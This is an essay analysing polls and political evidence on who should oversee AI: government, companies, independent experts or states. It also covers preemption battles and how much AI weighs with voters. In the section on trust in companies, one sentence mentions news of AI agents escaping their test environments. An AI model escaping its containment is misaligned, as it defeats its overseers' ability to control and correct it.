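A 52.5% share for the government's proposal can come from very different publics. If 5% of people always choose it and the other 95% choose at random between the two options, it gets 5% plus half of 95%, which is 52.5%. It gets the same share if nobody is indifferent, with 52.5% of people firmly wanting the government to write the rules and 47.5% just as firmly wanting companies to.

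These publics would require different responses from a politician. The indifferent one has no preference to carry out and would probably accept whichever arrangement the legislature chose. The divided one has a majority, and 52.5% is enough to win a referendum, but a government that acted on the survey alone would override nearly half the country without giving it a vote. Premise 2 is only just true of the divided public and has almost no content for the indifferent one.

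*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the average reported in a standard conjoint experiment can even indicate the opposite of what most people want, because it gives more weight to people with intense preferences. Suppose that a quarter of respondents always choose the government and the other three-quarters choose companies about 63% of the time. The government still wins 52.5% of choices, although three-quarters of respondents would rather leave the rules to companies. Nothing suggests that this describes the seven countries, but the average doesn't rule it out.

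Some survey evidence is consistent with the public splitting into a government side and a company side. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock (2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people with more trust in government were more in favour of regulating AI, while people with more trust in AI companies were less supportive of restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with more trust in government had a stronger preference for government rules.

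But their data give little support to a deep split. Respondents who trusted the government also tended to trust technology companies, with a correlation of 0.44, so many people trust both or neither. Even respondents with high trust in technology companies, who are the most likely to favor company rules, slightly preferred government rules on average. Political ideology also made little difference, although the researchers had predicted that the left would lean more towards government.

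Differences by knowledge and social position fit a third possibility, that a minority has a real preference and the rest have hardly any. Respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, a little under a quarter of the sample, preferred government more strongly than everyone else. So did people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. The gap between government and firms was 8.6 points wider among them than among people with none of those advantages. Part of this may be a difference between countries, since Chinese respondents preferred government most strongly and 35% of them had high incomes, compared with 13% of Americans. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned either comparison in advance, so both are weaker evidence than their main results.

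Some of the data that could distinguish an indifferent public from a divided one already exist. Each respondent saw about five pairs of proposals that differed on who would develop the rules. Someone choosing at random would have a one-in-sixteen chance of picking the same side all five times, while someone with a firm preference would almost always do so. The share of respondents who never changed sides would therefore help tell indifference from division. But the proposals usually differed in other ways too, so a person who prefers government might still choose a proposal that has companies develop the rules if it puts safety first. About a seventh of all the pairs, roughly 18,300, differed only in who would develop the rules. Those pairs would give the clearest evidence, although a typical respondent saw only one or two of them.

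Researchers can also use a computer to group respondents who make similar choices. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) does this with an earlier experiment in which Americans chose between hypothetical immigrants. One group ranked immigrants from Germany highest and those from Iraq lowest. Applied to AI oversight, the same method might find one group that prefers government and another that prefers companies, or only one large group whose choices depended solely on safety.

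The most direct test, which comes from Converse, would be to ask the same people again a year later. Almost everyone would choose the same side twice if the public were divided into firm camps, but only about 52.5% would if 95% of people were choosing at random. A "no preference" option would also help, since Lundgren and Tallberg made everyone choose. Until someone collects such data, the more plausible reading is that most people are indifferent and a better-informed minority leans towards government. This explains why the gap opened only after the first topic, why there was a tie in the workplace, and why no company camp was found among those who trust companies.

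### Are governments out of step with the public?

Lundgren and Tallberg interpret their results more confidently, concluding that citizens hold "broadly similar preferences" instead of "diffuse or fragmented attitudes", and that the major powers' approaches to AI don't match what people want. In their view, the American approach, which emphasizes innovation, self-regulation and national control, is the furthest from public preferences, including those of Americans, and the European Union's is the closest. They advise governments that want lasting support to give safety more weight, strengthen public oversight and invest in international coordination.

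The survey answers show patterns that people guessing at random wouldn't produce. Most of the predictions registered before the survey about who would choose what came true. Respondents who saw AI as a risk chose safety more often than those who saw it as an opportunity. Respondents who supported cooperation between countries at the expense of national sovereignty chose international rules more often, while those who disliked such cooperation showed almost no preference between international and national rules.

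The argument is strongest for safety, however, which was the only question on which the typical respondent had much of a preference. Americans chose safety over innovation 64.7% of the time, so a government that puts innovation first seems to be at odds with them. They chose government to write the rules 52.5% of the time and split evenly between national and international rules. An American president could leave regulation to the companies and to Washington without contradicting much in this experiment, as long as the result was safe. Other polls find much stronger hostility to self-regulation, possibly because their wording is very different.

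Lundgren and Tallberg count China's approach as diverging from citizens' preferences on whether rules should be national or international, although their own Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The divergence is from the average of seven countries, and no government takes its authority from that average. A preference can support an institution's mandate only if it belongs to the public that the institution would govern.

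Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and these ratings are the strongest evidence against premise 2. On average, respondents rated proposals developed by firms 0.07 points lower than those developed by governments. The least popular combination, national rules developed by technology firms to promote innovation, scored about 4.46. The most popular, international rules developed by governments to promote safety, scored about 4.81. Both scores are above the midpoint of 4, which meant neither supporting nor opposing a proposal. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that support for regulation does not depend on "specific institutional designs". If they are right, people don't object to having a regulator, but no particular regulator can claim that the public chose it over the alternatives.

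## Do the answers hold when the question changes?

Premise 3 of the argument for a mandate is that people still prefer the same institution when pollsters change the wording, the options or the stated costs. Two polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that they don't. In late September, 74% of American voters in a survey by HarrisX, the Harris Poll and a Harvard research centre supported creating a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (HarrisX, *Our Partnerships*). In October, only 33% of Americans in Navigator Research's poll put a new federal agency among the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI.

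Both polls may be accurate, because HarrisX's respondents judged one proposal on its own, while Navigator's had to choose from a list. If the two samples represent roughly the same public, at least 41% of people (74% minus 33%) support an agency that isn't among the three bodies they trust most.

### One federal agency, many results

In a February 2026 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, an even higher share of Americans, 80%, favoured a new federal agency that would "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems", recommend policies and enforce regulation (*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026). But the researchers had picked proposals that both parties' voters had supported in earlier surveys, so high numbers were to be expected.

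A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly conduct the Fox News polls. In December 2025 they asked voters to choose one overseer for AI, and voters split almost evenly between the technology industry, state governments and Congress (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Five months later the same firms asked how much responsibility each body should have. About half of voters gave a great deal to the industry, and about half gave a great deal to the federal government (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Fathom's *AI Governance* adds trust ratings from the spring of 2026. Fathom is a nonprofit that wants outside experts to have a larger role in overseeing AI, and it takes money from philanthropists but not from corporations.

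| Poll | What respondents did | Federal government | Companies | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 | Chose one overseer | 35% (Congress 24%, president 11%) | 28% | – |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | Favoured or opposed a new agency | 80% | – | – |
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Rated their trust in each | 51% (agencies) | 61% | 71% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Rated how much responsibility each should have | 51% | 54% | – |
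| HarrisX, September 2026 | Supported or opposed a bipartisan agency | 74% | – | – |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Chose up to three | 33% (new agency) | 21% | 48% |

Support for a federal overseer ranges from 33% to 80%, depending mostly on how many alternatives the question includes. When it includes none, three-quarters or more support one. About half approve when people can rate several bodies separately, and a third do when people have to compare them.

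The name of the body matters too. In a December 2025 poll of 1,800 registered voters commissioned by the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns to rein in large technology companies, only 36% trusted the Trump Administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 55% trusted it little or not at all (*National Tracking Poll #2512120*, 2026). A president would probably appoint the head of any real federal agency. HarrisX's respondents could ignore that, because the word "bipartisan" assured them that neither party would control the agency. A law can require members from both parties, but nobody can guarantee that they will act in a bipartisan way.

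The results for companies look even harder to reconcile. Fathom found that 61% trusted technology companies to ensure safeguards on AI, ten points more than federal agencies, yet only 21% picked AI companies in Navigator's poll. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none. Wording may explain some of the gap, since "tech companies" could suggest the maker of one's phone, and "the leaders of AI companies" a few famous executives. Some of it may also be a real loss of trust since the spring, because the Quinnipiac poll came out in late September, after months of news about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. The published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

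Independent experts came first in both polls that offered them as an option, even though the formats were very different. Fathom found the same order in all three of its surveys since 2024. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found 89% support for independent regulation, which CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes as support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. But people can think it important for any regulator to be independent without preferring a new one to, say, the existing regulators.

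The preference for independence is therefore the most likely to satisfy premise 3. But "independent" is an appealing word that mainly rules out control by the government or the industry, and support might well fall once people learned who would appoint the experts.

### National rules or state rules

Preemption is a federal law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision, but in November some Republicans in Congress considered attaching a similar one to the annual military spending bill. Groups on both sides commissioned polls.

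TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters on 22–24 November. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 75% wanted a single national policy. In the same month the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption, published a YouGov survey. The institute's *Poll* reports that 57% opposed blocking state regulation, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. Each group could cite its own poll to Congress as evidence that voters agreed with it.

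TechNet asked voters to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", "even if neither is exactly right". A voter who wanted both levels of government involved had to pick one. So did a voter with no opinion, although most of the other AI policy questions offered a "don't know" option, which between 11% and 22% chose.

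In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which has no stake in the dispute, asked a more neutral question about whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% were not sure. If the unsure third had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the federal share would have been 68.5%, close to the 71% TechNet got when it first asked its question. So TechNet was right that voters with a view prefer the federal government to lead, by more than three to one, but perhaps a quarter of its majority had no view.

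TechNet also asked its question twice. In between, respondents answered a dozen others, most of which gave reasons to prefer national rules, such as Chinese competition and the burden on start-ups. Only one included the opposing case, that federal regulation is too slow. Support rose from 71% to 75%. The small rise suggests that the preference doesn't depend heavily on the sponsor's arguments, which is a point in TechNet's favour. TechNet was less careful in its summary, where it reported that 68% think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. The statement they agreed with concerned "*national* security standards", which few people would expect a local authority to set.

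The Institute for Family Studies asked voters whether they wanted Congress to use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Some people may have objected to putting an unrelated measure in a military bill, and the question didn't mention any national rules that might replace the state ones. The institute's earlier poll, from September 2025, is even weaker evidence. Respondents chose whether Congress should give priority to making chatbots safer for children or to advancing and subsidising the AI industry, with preemption counted under the industry option. They favoured child safety by nine to one, but could have done so without having any opinion about state laws.

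Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had organised a coalition of 77 organisations against the ten-year ban, polled 1,022 voters in May 2025. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting the ban in the budget bill, with Republicans opposed by 50% to 31%. Opposition was almost the same in the institute's November survey, which used a different pollster and asked about a different bill and length of ban. Opposition to simply blocking the states therefore seems fairly solid, though both sponsors were campaigning against the ban.

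The TechNet and Institute for Family Studies polls are compatible. If their samples represent the same voters, at least 28% (71% + 57% − 100%) want a single national policy and also oppose the provision that would block state laws. A parent in Ohio might reasonably want Congress to write rules for chatbots and want the state to keep its own until Congress does. Common Sense Media found that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In TechNet's own poll, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

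The polls come closer to contradicting each other when their statements include a reason. TechNet told half its sample that individual states should not control AI development for the rest of the country, and 64% agreed. In Common Sense Media's poll, 81% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". If opinion hadn't changed in the six months between the polls, at least 45% of voters would have agreed with both. Respondents were probably reacting to the reasons, since most people dislike both one state's politicians making rules for everyone and governments standing by while a risk grows.

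Neither camp's poll asked about the bargain that supporters of preemption usually offer, in which Congress sets national rules that replace state laws. Voters' answers would surely depend on how strict those rules were. A national standard that required every powerful model to pass a government test might win over many who oppose preemption, and one that required nothing might lose many of TechNet's 75%. The polls therefore don't establish the public support that either side claims. They also offer little support for preemption by presidential order, which the White House was considering that November. In TechNet's own survey, 49% wanted Congress to decide on AI laws and 17% wanted the president to.

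### What happens when the question names a price

Support for making companies prove that their AI is safe hardly changes when pollsters mention a drawback. Fathom asked people to rate several principles, then asked again with a drawback attached to each. The second time, 87% still thought it important to hold companies accountable even if this created liability risks for them, and 86% valued verification even if it slowed innovation. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were against.

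Hearing the opposing arguments doesn't seem to reduce support much either. In the summer of 2025 the Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 people a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts on both sides had reviewed this material. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 79% then favoured a government-run test for any new AI program that would make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and 78% favoured government audits of programs already in use. Respondents knew from the wording that the government would do the testing, so these are among the best results for any public regulator.

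Those costs fall mainly on companies, and few respondents would notice them. The loss of American control affects answers much more. In Fathom's survey, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) until researchers understand the risks better, but only about half supported international coordination to manage the slowdown. Support fell further when respondents were told that the United States would have to give up some control over its own AI decisions. When they had to choose, 49% preferred international coordination and 41% preferred full American control. Balara reports a similar split in the May 2026 Fox News poll, with 51% for coordinating with other countries and 49% for acting independently.

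International oversight looks far more popular when the question mentions no downside. The Program for Public Consultation found 77% in favour of a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. In its 2025 survey, 74% favoured a treaty banning weapons that choose when to fire without a person's command, with a UN agency to enforce it. Yet only 21% of Navigator's respondents put an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, among their three most trusted regulators. People could hold both views, because enforcing a weapons ban is a narrower job than regulating AI in general. A campaigner for an international AI regulator shouldn't quote the 77% without the 49%, because any regulator with real power would take some control away from the US government.

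Answers are less predictable when the question mentions competition with China. In September 2026, 66% of HarrisX's respondents put a regulatory agency ahead of competition with China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that a Politico poll published that month found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. An earlier question in the Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) described the risk of strict regulation in terms of China. In response, 43% thought lightly regulated companies were the bigger risk, 33% thought strict regulation was, and 23% were unsure. People are much less willing to accept "falling behind," which means losing, than "competition," which can continue while a regulator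 works.

### Can a majority contradict itself?

Most of the disagreement so far comes from pollsters asking different questions. Someone can consistently support a federal agency, trust experts more and oppose a ban on state laws. But polls could also conflict because individuals change their answers, or because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in the winter of 2026 and again that summer, and calculated how closely each person's second answers matched the first, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Four questions about AI scored between 0.55 and 0.66, so people's views were fairly consistent but far from fixed. Annenberg didn't repeat the question about federal or state leadership, so nobody knows how many of the 52% who chose the federal government would do so again.

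Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every voter is consistent. Suppose voters rank a federal agency, independent experts and state regulators in the following ways.

- 35% want uniform national rules, so they rank the federal agency first, the experts second and the states last.
- 33% distrust Washington, so they rank the experts first, the states second and the federal agency last.
- 32% want elected governments in charge, preferably nearby, so they rank the states first, the federal agency second and the experts last.

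The federal agency beats the experts by 67% to 33%, because the groups of 35% and 32% both prefer it. The experts beat the states by 68% to 32%, but the states beat the federal agency by 65% to 35%. Whichever institution the government creates, about two-thirds of the public would prefer one of the others.

Three pollsters could each ask about a different pair and find a large majority for a different institution, without loaded wording or any respondent changing their mind. A legislature that voted on the institutions in pairs could get any of the three results, because the institution that entered last would always win. For example, if it voted first on experts against states, the experts would win and then lose to the federal agency. A single vote in which everyone named a favourite would also choose the federal agency, with 35%, although 65% prefer state regulators to it.

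In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker argued from voting cycles that a vote can't be relied on to show the will of the people. Different fair voting methods can produce different winners from the same opinions, and a politician can exploit this by controlling the order of votes or introducing a new option. Observers usually can't tell whether the voters or the manipulation produced a result, so Riker concluded that nobody can treat it as the people's will. He valued elections instead because they let voters remove officials they dislike. On this view, no poll or vote among several AI regulators could reveal which one the public wants.

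Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are possible but very rare. He re-examined the historical cases Riker and others had offered and found that nearly all of them were mistaken or trivial. Riker had argued that the American presidential election of 1860 hid a cycle, but Mackie's estimates of voters' rankings showed none. People's rankings tend to be similar enough to prevent cycles, since most voters agree, for example, on which option lies between the extremes. Mackie also argued that Riker's defence of elections undermines itself. If votes reveal nothing about what people want, a vote to remove an official doesn't show that voters wanted him gone.

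Mackie makes the stronger case about politics in general, but his evidence comes from issues on which voters had real rankings. If a very large public chose at random among the six possible rankings of three institutions, a cycle would appear about 9% of the time, and its majorities would be tiny and reflect guesses. The RAND survey and Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment suggested that many people have no firm view about who should oversee AI, so a cycle in a poll on the subject could easily mean nothing. None of the published polls would reveal one anyway, because that requires asking the same people to rank the institutions or to choose between every pair. The polls that offered several overseers asked for a favourite, a top three or separate ratings.

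In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended the public in another way. They examined half a century of American polls, including 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had repeated in identical words. Opinion hadn't changed significantly on 58% of them, and where it had, the change was usually an understandable response to events or new information. They accepted that many individuals give unstable answers, but argued that random errors cancel out in a large sample, so the public as a whole can still have sensible and stable views.

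Individual answers shifted quite a lot between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, but the share expecting AI to harm the country went only from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. But opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, as a controversy over them spread across the country.

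But Page and Shapiro's argument works only for random errors. A question that mentions China pushes many respondents in the same direction, and a larger sample can't cancel that. Their evidence also shows only that the public gives steady answers to a question repeated word for word. Premise 3 requires steady answers to different questions about the same institution, which is a harder standard to meet. The federal agency's 33% and 74% could both stay the same for fifty years without showing that the public had chosen it.

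### A mandate against self-governance?

Two findings hold under every change. Majorities want more AI regulation than they have, whoever commissions the poll. Large majorities also want AI companies to meet requirements that the companies didn't set themselves, even when the question mentions slower progress or respondents have heard the other side. Both findings describe how oversight should work, and several institutions could provide it. A federal agency, the fifty states or a panel of experts with legal powers could each impose safety tests.

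The public might instead have ruled out self-governance by companies without choosing among the other institutions. In the 2023 YouGov poll, voters preferred government regulation to self-regulation by 57% to 18%. A poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, asked people to choose between mandatory testing, voluntary testing by the companies and no testing. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71% chose mandatory testing and 17% voluntary. In Fathom's survey, people preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%.

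If this rejection is real, cycles can't undermine it. If all three groups in the hypothetical example ranked self-governance last, majority preferences would still cycle among the federal agency, the experts and the states, but self-governance would lose to each of them.

Several results point the other way. The May 2026 Fox News poll, in which 54% wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility, is the easiest to explain. "Responsibility" can mean either the power to regulate or a duty to behave well. People hold drug makers responsible for safe medicines and still want the government to test them. Fathom's finding that 61% trust technology companies is also compatible with rejecting self-governance, because at least 14% of respondents must have both trusted the companies and preferred shared decisions to leaving decisions to them.

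The December 2025 Fox News poll is a more serious problem. The industry came first with 28%, and although the three government options together got 61%, the figures don't show that any one of them would have beaten the industry in a two-way choice. About one voter in ten wanted no regulation, and most of them would presumably choose the industry over Congress, which would bring it to about 38%. If a third of those who chose the states or the president also preferred the industry to Congress, the industry would win. This is quite possible, since only 32% of HarrisX's voters approved of Congress in September 2026, and Fathom's respondents trusted technology companies more than elected officials, by 61% to 37%.

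The strongest contrary evidence is Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which government rules did only slightly better than company rules. But the companies would only have written the rules, and respondents may have assumed that someone else would enforce them.

These results support a narrower claim than the campaigners make. Most Americans don't want AI companies to be the only check on themselves. They don't object to companies having a large part in writing the rules, and many might prefer the companies to a Congress or president they distrusted. Opposition to self-regulation is strongest when the alternative is an independent body or a body the question doesn't specify.

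Even this narrower claim wouldn't amount to a mandate, because premise 5 requires a binding vote and nobody has held one on it. A majority against an option is also harder to act on than a majority for one, because a legislature that agrees to reject self-governance still has to agree on a replacement, and companies go on regulating themselves until it does.

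## How much the issue weighs with voters

Premise 4 of the argument for a mandate is that the public gives its preference enough weight to matter politically. Political scientists call this weight salience, meaning how important an issue is to someone compared with other issues. Salience differs from support, which is the side a person takes, and from strength of feeling, which is how firmly they take it. Someone may firmly oppose changing the clocks twice a year but never choose a candidate because of it.

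Support for a policy and the priority people give the issue can also change at very different speeds. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI, already a majority, rose by six points in Navigator Research's polls. Over the same months, the share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled from 7% to 21%, with readings of 11% in August and 16% in September.

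### Rising fast from a low base

In October AI was level with crime and taxes on Navigator's list, but 61% of people picked inflation and living costs, 44% the economy and jobs, and 41% health care. Asking people for their top five issues also makes minor issues look more important, since someone picking five at random from a list of 20 would include AI a quarter of the time. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that polls for Democrats, surveyed 8,559 people in January and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year.

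Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI ranked last of 13 issues that people said they cared about in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was sponsored by Who Decides, a nonprofit that New York state legislator Alex Bores launched that month to give the public more say over AI. He had reason to hope for a higher ranking, which makes this one more believable. The result is compatible with Navigator's because the polls listed different issues and because a person can want Congress to deal with an issue that matters little to them personally.

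Pollsters get higher figures when people can rate each issue separately. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters in an AP-NORC poll of 8–12 October wanted new AI laws to be among the next Congress's highest priorities. About as many gave that priority to investigating the Trump administration, while eight in ten gave it to lowering the cost of living and seven in ten to ending the war with Iran. In another AP-NORC poll that month, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Associated Press, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). If the two samples represent roughly the same public, at least one person in five thinks AI is developing too fast but doesn't consider new laws a top priority.

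Two other large pollsters found much the same order of concerns before the November midterm elections. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top. The Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Its overview names five other issues that a majority called very important, from the future of democracy (73%) to foreign policy (57%), and AI isn't one of them.

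Evidence from other countries is thinner, partly because pollsters have seldom asked. In 2025, the list of worries in Ipsos's monthly survey *What Worries the World*, which covers about 30 countries, included childhood obesity and access to credit but not AI. In Britain's 2024 general election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but polls showed that voters were mainly concerned with the cost of living, the health service and immigration. This makes it hard to argue that Labour's AI pledge won it many votes.

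The American rise may not last. Much of it came in a few weeks of alarming news, including the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, in September. A week later Bores said that the urgency of the issue had "changed a lot" (Gioino 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). The economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), in which alarming events make the public suddenly enthusiastic about solving a problem, people then realise what the solution would cost, and their attention drifts elsewhere while the problem remains. Public attention to AI might not follow this pattern if alarming events continue.

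### Could AI decide an election?

Voters can care about an issue without it affecting their vote. In *The American Voter* (1960), Angus Campbell and his colleagues argued that an issue influences people's votes only if they have an opinion on it, care about it at least a little, and think one party is closer to their opinion than the other. Most Americans have an opinion on regulating AI, and a growing minority care about it a good deal, but about half don't think either party is closer to their view.

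In October Ipsos (2026) asked Americans which party they trusted to do a better job on 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither, the highest "neither" share for any issue, ahead of reducing corruption in government at 41%. The "neither" share on AI had been 51% in April, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, and in July 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. So neither party had gained much trust while AI was climbing the list of priorities. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) suggests why, arguing that voters have no idea what most Democrats want to do about regulating AI models. When its reporter asked Senator Ed Markey in May what Democrats would do differently on AI, even something small, if they controlled Congress, he said they would hold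 hearings.

Individual candidates can still differ on an issue when their parties don't. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models, and ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026 on that record. Leading the Future, a political committee funded partly by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $7.6 million against him. Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, spent in his favor. Gioino reports that outside spending exceeded $40 million, the most in any House primary of that election cycle.

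Bores lost narrowly. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks backfired, since Bores had been polling in single digits before they began. Brad Carson, the chair of Public First, had said beforehand that a very narrow loss would prove political support for AI regulation, though he warned against reading too much into the result. His warning is more convincing, because a ballot records only a name, as Dahl said of presidential elections, and spending on that scale makes almost any candidate better known. Calvin and Carson also wanted politicians to believe that voters reward support for AI safety.

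Data centers are the AI-related issue most likely to cost a politician votes. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building them in their area, and only 8% like such officials. But the local ballot measures of November 2026 suggested that people mostly object to the effects on their bills, land and water, which no overseer of AI models would address.

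### Does policy follow opinion more closely on salient issues?

Salience matters to the argument for a mandate partly because it affects whether politicians do what people want. In "The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy" (2003), the American sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed about thirty studies of how public opinion affects policy. He concluded that the effect is substantial, larger on salient issues, and still strong after researchers allow for the influence of interest groups and political parties.

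Burstein also warned against generalising from these studies, and in 2006 he argued that their estimates were probably too high. Researchers can study only issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters mostly ask about issues the public already cares about. The studies therefore omit much of what legislatures do, and politicians can probably ignore the public most safely on the omitted issues. For most of its history, the question of who should check AI models was one of these omitted issues.

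"The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012), by the Columbia political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compares public opinion on 39 policies with the law in each American state. Most national polls include too few people from a small state to show what that state wants. Lax and Phillips therefore used national data to estimate the views of each type of person, by traits such as age, race and education, and then weighted those estimates by how many people of each type live in each state.

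Lax and Phillips asked whether state policy is responsive to public opinion and whether it is congruent with it. Policy is responsive if a state is more likely to have a policy when more of its people want it, and congruent if the law matches what the majority wants. If states adopted a policy only when 70% of their people supported it, policy would respond to opinion, but a state with 60% support would go without it, against the majority's wishes. They found that policy was highly responsive but congruent only about half the time. Congruence was higher on salient issues, and in states with more professional legislatures or with term limits.

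This result is a reason to doubt that regulation must follow from a poll showing 66% support. But the study can't fully explain why salience helps. Lax and Phillips measured salience by newspaper coverage, and newspapers cover an issue partly because politicians are already acting on it. Some of the apparent effect of public attention may therefore be the effect of political action on coverage.

Salience doesn't guarantee results either. Gun control has been a prominent issue in American politics for decades, and support for background checks is close to 90% in both parties. Gioino notes that Congress still rarely acts, and the usual explanation is that organised lobbying outweighs a large but scattered majority. She thinks AI is following the same course.

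### The fight over state AI laws

The most important American dispute about who should oversee AI has been over whether federal law should override state AI laws, and it tests what moves politicians. After the House voted in May 2025 for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban in the Senate so that states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. At the end of June he agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including those protecting children online. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment removing the ban.

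The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked the idea, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he saw that it had lost. The contest was over a handful of Republican votes in the preceding days, so the question is what persuaded those senators.

A majority of voters opposed the ban when Common Sense Media polled them in May, so its defeat matched public opinion. Few senators would have wanted to defend a vote that blocked child-safety laws. But it's unlikely that many voters were paying attention. Even five months later, only 7% of Navigator's respondents put AI in their top five issues, and the ban was one provision in a huge bill about taxes and health care.

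State governments had more at stake and objected more loudly. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban in May, followed by more than 260 state legislators in June. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to their party's leaders in Congress days before the vote. The governors were defending their own powers and in some cases laws they had just signed, such as Tennessee's 2024 law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. For a Republican senator, a governor of the same party was harder to ignore than a children's charity.

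Groups campaigning for children and consumers opposed the ban, while much of the technology industry and its investors supported it. The ban would probably have survived if lobbying money had decided the vote.

Industry and its allies tried again in the autumn, failed to get preemption into the military spending bill, and then got much of what they wanted from the president. On 11 December 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". It also directed the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws and threatened to cut some grants to states that had them. The White House said it wouldn't target laws preventing fraud or protecting consumers and children. The states had been hardest to beat on these subjects, and a fight over them would have been the least popular.

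The order didn't stop states from regulating AI, Levy (2026) found six months later in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. States had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and both Republican and Democratic states, including Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon, had restricted chatbots. The Illinois legislature voted almost unanimously for a bill requiring developers of the largest models to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety policies. By June the White House had given no sign of suing any state or withholding money.

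In Republican-led Florida, the House refused to advance an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted, because its speaker thought regulation should be left to Washington. In Utah, also Republican-led, a bill modelled on the New York and California laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo opposing it. Utah's legislators were willing to regulate AI, though, since they also required developers to mark content that their systems had made or altered. Pressure from Trump explains the different outcomes of the two Utah bills better than a difference in public opinion would. But that pressure had limits. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had been publicly defiant over AI safety for months, won his race for the Utah state Senate in June, according to Axios.

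Congress neither preempted state AI rules nor passed national ones to replace them. In June, leading members of both parties harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft. The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book* notes that few AI bills have passed despite broad agreement among voters, and reports fears that the money spent against Bores will make politicians more cautious.

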